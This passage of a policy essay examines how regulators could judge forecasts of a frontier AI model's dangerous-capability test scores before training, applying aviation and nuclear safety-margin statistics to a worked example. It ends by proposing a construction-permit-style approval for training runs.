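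The Commission's guidelines, published six months later, partly address this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. They don't count the computation a model uses each time it answers. When OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, the model's training computation stayed the same.

A training threshold becomes less informative when other methods contribute a larger share of a model's ability, even if pretraining still works. Pretraining does still matter, or Anthropic would have had little reason to delay it. Caputo also recognised that companies might find new ways to turn computation into progress, which would preserve the advantage of the largest ones.

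The threshold can also cover too many models. The Code of Practice's chairs say on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website that they wrote the Code assuming about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. Some estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them not among the most advanced.

Caputo recommends more transparency, more regulatory staff and expertise, and monitoring of data, new algorithms and the computation used to run models. Such monitoring would give regulators a better picture of where capability comes from. It would be harder to require before training, because a company knows how many chips it has reserved but not which new methods its researchers will discover before the model is finished.

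## An AI forecast put through the aviation and nuclear requirements

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times the computation of its largest so far. Its regulator tests how well models can break into computer networks, scores them from 0 to 100, and bars the release of any model that scores above 70. The developer fits a curve to its smaller models' scores and forecasts that the new model will score 62. It has made 12 blind forecasts of this kind before, and their errors (actual score minus forecast) averaged zero with a standard deviation of 4 points.

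The forecast is 8 points below the limit. That margin would be enough under the FAA's method for seats, but not under the usual standard for realistic reactor calculations.

### Working out the margin

The seat method subtracts 1.645 standard deviations from the limit:

70 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 63.4

The forecast of 62 is below this working limit, so it passes. If the errors follow a normal distribution and their true standard deviation is 4, the finished model will exceed 70 in about 1 in 44 such cases.

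This treats the standard deviation of 4 as exact. With only 12 cases, a forecaster can look more accurate than it is by luck, and the developer can be 95% confident only that the true standard deviation is below about 6.2. If it were 6.2, the model would exceed the limit in about one case in ten. The true average error is also uncertain.

A 95/95 statement has to allow for both uncertainties. For normally distributed errors and 12 cases, standard statistical tables replace 1.645 with 2.736:

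70 − 2.736 × 4 ≈ 59.1

Now 62 is too high, because with this method the developer can claim only that the score will be below about 73. To pass, the developer would have to cut the standard deviation of its forecast errors to 2.9 points, or show the same accuracy over nearly 70 forecasts.

Both calculations assume normal errors, which 12 cases cannot establish. Reactor analysts avoid the assumption by reporting the highest of 59 results. Suppose the developer tries the same with its 12 errors, and the worst of them was a forecast 7 points too low. Adding 7 to 62 gives a bound of 69, which looks like a pass. But the confidence that the largest of 12 errors covers at least 95% of cases is:

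1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

A regulator could hardly accept 46% confidence. At four large training runs a year, the developer would need almost 15 years to collect 59 comparisons.

The nuclear calculation seems fairer here, because the seat method suits a quantity that engineers have tested often enough to know its scatter well, and this developer doesn't know its own scatter that well.

Even 12 may be an overcount. Perhaps the forecasts covered three training runs, with four tests for each. A model that turns out better than expected will probably beat all four of its forecasts, so the errors within a run are not independent. If they were identical, the developer would have only three comparisons. The factor for three cases is 7.656, which would lower the working limit to about 39.

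### Why 59 reruns of the curve would not help

The developer could easily produce 59 forecasts by refitting its curve 59 times, each time to a different random selection of its small models. Suppose the forecasts range from 60.4 to 63.8. The highest is a valid 95/95 bound on the forecasts that such refitting produces, so it shows how much the forecast depends on noise in the small models' scores.

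None of the 59 fits includes a score from a model of the planned size. If the ability rises faster than the curve beyond the tested range, all 59 forecasts will be too low. A reactor company's 59 runs have the same weakness. The developer has only 12 past forecasts that can be compared with actual results, and refitting the curve does not add to that number.

### The requirements that are not about margins

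| Requirement | Position of AI forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| A defined quantity | Met for a test score, but not for the danger it represents |
| Repeatable measurement | Often unmet, but developers could meet it |
| Blind prediction | Rarely met, but easy to meet |
| A validation domain that covers the planned run | Obstacle of principle when the run is the largest yet |
| Smaller models as scaled tests | Partly met |
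| Independent review | Mostly unmet, but possible |
| A later check with power to stop release | Partly met, and could be stronger |

A test score is at least as precise a quantity as fuel cladding temperature if the developer names the test version, the harness and the number of attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers can connect such a score to a risk by deciding the capability level at which misuse could occur, then translating that level into a score on a set of tasks.

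Translating a test score into a level of risk is the weak part. Caputo points out that many tests show what a model can do but not how its abilities relate to the risks. The cladding limit came from experiments on brittle metal, but nobody has done a comparable experiment to show that serious harm becomes likely at a score of 70 and not at 60. Carpenter and Ezell draw a similar contrast with medicines, where regulators mostly know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure how often it does.

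The margin depends on how repeatable the tests are. The FAA advises that the required agreement between a seat model and a crash test should be no stricter than the accuracy of the test data. Suppose repeated tests of the same finished AI model have a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer's 4 points include this noise, so the forecasting method itself contributes only √(4² − 3²), or about 2.6. Averaling four repeats of each test would halve the noise to 1.5 and reduce the developer's 4 points to about 3.0. The 95/95 working limit would rise from 59.1 to 61.7, so better measurement alone would almost be enough for the forecast to pass. Changing the harness can affect scores more than ordinary noise does, and it moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 30 points.

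Blind prediction would take very little effort. The developer would send every forecast to the regulator before training starts. Otherwise, it could make 20 forecasts, report the best 12, and show a much smaller standard deviation than all 20 would give. AI forecasts have no register like the one for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company can't easily hide a clinical trial, partly because it has to register the drug with the regulator before studying it in people.

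The validation domain is a harder problem, because a run ten times larger than any before it lies outside the tested range of sizes. The developer can still show how its method performed on earlier jumps of the same length. The 12 forecasts are relevant evidence if each was for a model ten times larger than those used to fit the curve, but if they were for threefold jumps, the 4 points describe an easier task. The developer could also split the jump in two by training a model about 3.2 times larger than its current one, checking the forecast, and then going 3.2 times further. This would take about a third more computation.

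Small AI models have an advantage over the test rigs that engineers built for the AP600, because they are working models made by the same process as large ones, whereas the rigs had no nuclear fuel. But the engineers could use scaling ratios to judge when a rig would behave like the plant. AI developers can keep some ratios constant, such as the amount of training data per parameter, but nobody has shown that equal ratios make small and large models acquire an ability in the same way. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, notes that aircraft designers used to test balsa models in wind tunnels but never fitted engines to one and called it a product. Designers could learn about airflow from a balsa model, but very little else. Similarly, a small AI model may be a good guide to a larger model's loss but a poor guide to its ability to attack computer networks.

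Independent review of AI forecasts is possible in principle. It proved valuable for the AP1000, where NRC staff found a gap in the tests only by redoing Westinghouse's analysis. A reviewer of an AI forecast would need the small models' results and enough expertise to refit the curve. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Published documents help outsiders, but recalculating a company's forecast is much more useful than reading it.

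Americans disagree about who should do the reviewing. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants a new agency and cites the NRC as a precedent. He would prefer it to be independent of the president but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions probably prevent Congress from making it so. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that industry and government might settle on something like FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokers. Any of these bodies could review a forecast competently if it had the data and did not depend on the developer's goodwill.

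A later check is feasible because the regulator can test the finished model. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and the US government has shown that it can force a withdrawal. But the check has to come early enough, because a developer can start using a finished model internally without anyone outside the company noticing. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell observe that it is very hard to build a dam or a reactor outside the regulator's control.

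### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Much of this literature is about weapons, international bodies and rivalry between states, and work on domestic safety regulation is relatively new. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, which is hard to monitor, that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it does not fit, because it supplies concepts and shows what will not work. The invented forecast illustrates this. It fails the nuclear standard because it has been compared with reality too few times, a problem the developer can address.

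A person can also accept nuclear methods without believing that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. Khlaaf (2023) wrote in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* that the argument that AI could cause extinction depended on the "hypothetical and unproven" risk that current language models would soon lead to artificial general intelligence.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) defends the aviation comparison. It takes the requirement that a critical function such as flight control fail less than once in a billion hours as proof that regulators can set numerical limits for very complex systems. It adds that no recorded airliner crash has been due to a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. However, a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers cannot demonstrate the figure by running the system. They infer it from the failure rates of parts and the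 way the design combines them, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. The safety record also depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software responded to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified.

#### AI has no conservation laws

Unlike an airflow program, a scaling law is not based on physical laws. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats risk limits like those for jet engines and reactors as a research goal, and says that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about the most advanced systems. *Correctness, confidence, and context* is more pessimistic and argues that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the assurance that safety engineering needs.

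Reactor simulation programs also contain fitted formulas, which regulators accept within the range of the experiments behind them. An AI developer has no conservation laws to rely on, so it lacks the best reason for trusting a curve outside that range and needs more comparisons between forecasts and test results. This therefore seems to rule out letting a forecast replace the test of a finished model. It is a weaker objection to using a forecast to decide whether training may begin, because a later test can still catch an error in the forecast.

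#### Abilities may appear suddenly

If a skill is absent in every small model and then appears in a larger one, the developer has no trend to extrapolate. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, concedes that its method of predicting abilities from loss may miss such jumps. It suggests testing saved versions of the model throughout training, with very frequent tests that need little compute and the full set at regular intervals.

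These tests would limit how far training could continue after a jump, though they would not predict one. If the developer tests after every 5% of the run, it will notice a jump before training has gone much more than 5% further. But a partly trained model may look weaker than it is until someone has trained it to follow instructions and use tools. The developer would have to do some of this extra training at each important checkpoint, which takes time and money.

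#### Training methods keep changing

A developer's past forecasts are evidence about the methods in use when it made them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training or model design could raise the scores attainable with a given amount of computation. Regulators make a company validate its engineering model again after a change of theory, and they expect it to use the same frozen version of a program for the tests and the licence calculation. An AI forecast could likewise apply only to a named training method.

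However, developers change their methods all the time. If the invented developer made four forecasts a year and changed its method substantially every year, it would never have more than about four comparisons for its current method. The 95/95 factor for four cases is 5.144, which puts the working limit at about 49. This objection has no neat answer, because a developer that keeps changing its methods will struggle to build up a long forecasting record for any of them.

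#### Users can get more out of a model later

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that once engineers have validated a system in aerospace or nuclear power, the argument for its safety stays largely fixed until the design changes. With AI, people discover new abilities after release, and the provider may alter the model without notice. Companies have been slow to allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for its treatment of improvements made after training, because the framework only implied that such improvements would lead to new tests. The paper added that reasoning models worsen the problem, since users can often improve the models' performance by using more computation for each answer.

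The developer should therefore forecast the best score that anyone is likely to reach, rather than the score when training ends. That score may even be easier to forecast, because Zhang and colleagues found that scores before later training often fell when developers used more computation, while the upper level of scores after later training rose much more consistently.

Suppose the developer's earlier models gained 6 points in the year after release as people found better ways to use them. If the original forecast left out this gain, the figure to compare with the limit is 68, which fails even under the seat method. Any approval should also have an expiry date, because no one can forecast every future technique.

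#### Harm can occur before release

An AI model can act as soon as its developer connects it to tools, even if nobody outside the company has access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models internally, leaves aviation and nuclear power out of its main comparison. This is partly because accidents with test aircraft and test reactors are usually more local than the spread of a toxic chemical or a germ, which the study uses as a closer parallel to AI.

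Its appendix still contains a useful lesson from test flights. An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can fly a new aircraft for research. The certificate limits the flights to a stated purpose and a designated area away from densely populated places. A regulator could similarly restrict the first uses of a new AI model to certain staff and tasks, on computers cut off from the internet.

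The study also argues that the EU's AI Act can already apply once a company makes a system available for its own use, though not to the research before that point. It proposes that one team inside the company test each new system and a separate board decide whether staff may use it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally sceptical of new rules but finds it more practical to evaluate a model before it helps develop its successor than to ban self-improving AI. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide. A company board is poorly placed to decide, since the company has paid for the model and wants to use it.

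This is the most serious of the five objections. A reactor cannot operate until it is loaded with fuel, which keeps construction separate from operation. An AI developer has to create that separation with security measures, which can fail.

### A forecast modelled on a construction permit

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes rules that would give forecasts a formal role before training begins. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs. The government could later require risk assessments and eventually advance approval, as it does for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

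*Certified Safe* proposes a detailed version of such an approval, adapted mainly from the FAA's type certification. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would submit the model's design, a training schedule, its safety measures and its arrangements for secure data centres. It would also predict the model's scores at several checkpoints and give a tolerance for each. A board that included independent experts would check the reasoning. If a score fell outside its tolerance, the developer would have to revise its later predictions. The board could stop the run if it would not have approved it on the revised predictions.

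*Certified Safe* argues that developers would have good reason to forecast accurately, because a forecast that was too high would require expensive, unnecessary security and one that was too low could lead to a pause. But a developer might still do better by forecasting low, since it would certainly have to pay for the extra security and might never face the pause. The FAA encourages seat manufacturers to use models that err on the safe side, which for a dangerous capability means forecasting too high. The regulator would have to push developers in that direction by requiring a larger margin from those with a record of low forecasts.

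A permit for the hypothetical developer could borrow from this proposal and from section 50.35, the NRC's rule on construction permits. It would allow the developer to train one specified model, up to a stated amount of computation, and to test it in isolation. The developer could not release the model, use it for ordinary work or use it to help build a successor. Like a construction permit, it would not approve the safety of the finished product.

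The developer would have to supply:

1. A forecast for a named test, harness and number of attempts, with a 95/95 bound and an estimate of what later training and better tools could add.
2. Every earlier blind forecast, including the failures, with the size of each jump in computation and the training method used.
3. A list of the questions it cannot yet answer, the experiments that should settle them, and a date for each.
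4. Security suitable for a model at the upper bound of the forecast.
5. The data from its small models, so that an independent reviewer can repeat the calculation.

The fourth item could allow the invented developer to train the model. The forecast's upper bound of about 73 is above the limit for release, so the forecast cannot show that the model will comply. But training could still go ahead if the developer's security and isolation were good enough for a model that scored 73, or 79 if the forecast left out the 6 points from later improvements. The permit would require less certainty than a decision on release because the regulator would still test the finished model. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning for Fermi 1's construction permit.

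The regulator would also have to choose the tolerances at the checkpoints. Suppose there are five, the forecasts are unbiased and each error has a standard deviation of 4 points. With a tolerance of 6.6 points (1.645 standard deviations), each checkpoint has a 5% chance of pausing a run that is going as expected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. A tolerance of 10.9 points reduces this to about 1.5%, but a model could then be 10 points more capable than forecast without triggering a pause. The narrower tolerance seems better if a pause delays the run by days, and the wider one if it delays the run by months.

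A score above the tolerance would suspend the permit until the regulator had accepted a revised forecast. The permit would become void if the developer:

- used more computation than the permit allowed, or changed the training method or data substantially;
- had left out an earlier forecast, or found an error that moved the prediction by more than an agreed number of points;
- used the model for anything beyond the permitted tests;
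- could no longer keep the model secure or isolated.

The developer would then have to stop training, secure the partly trained model and apply again. If it finished the run, the regulator would test the model with the best available elicitation and refuse release if the score was above 70, regardless of the forecast or how much the developer had spent. Either way, the result would go into the developer's record as its thirteenth comparison.
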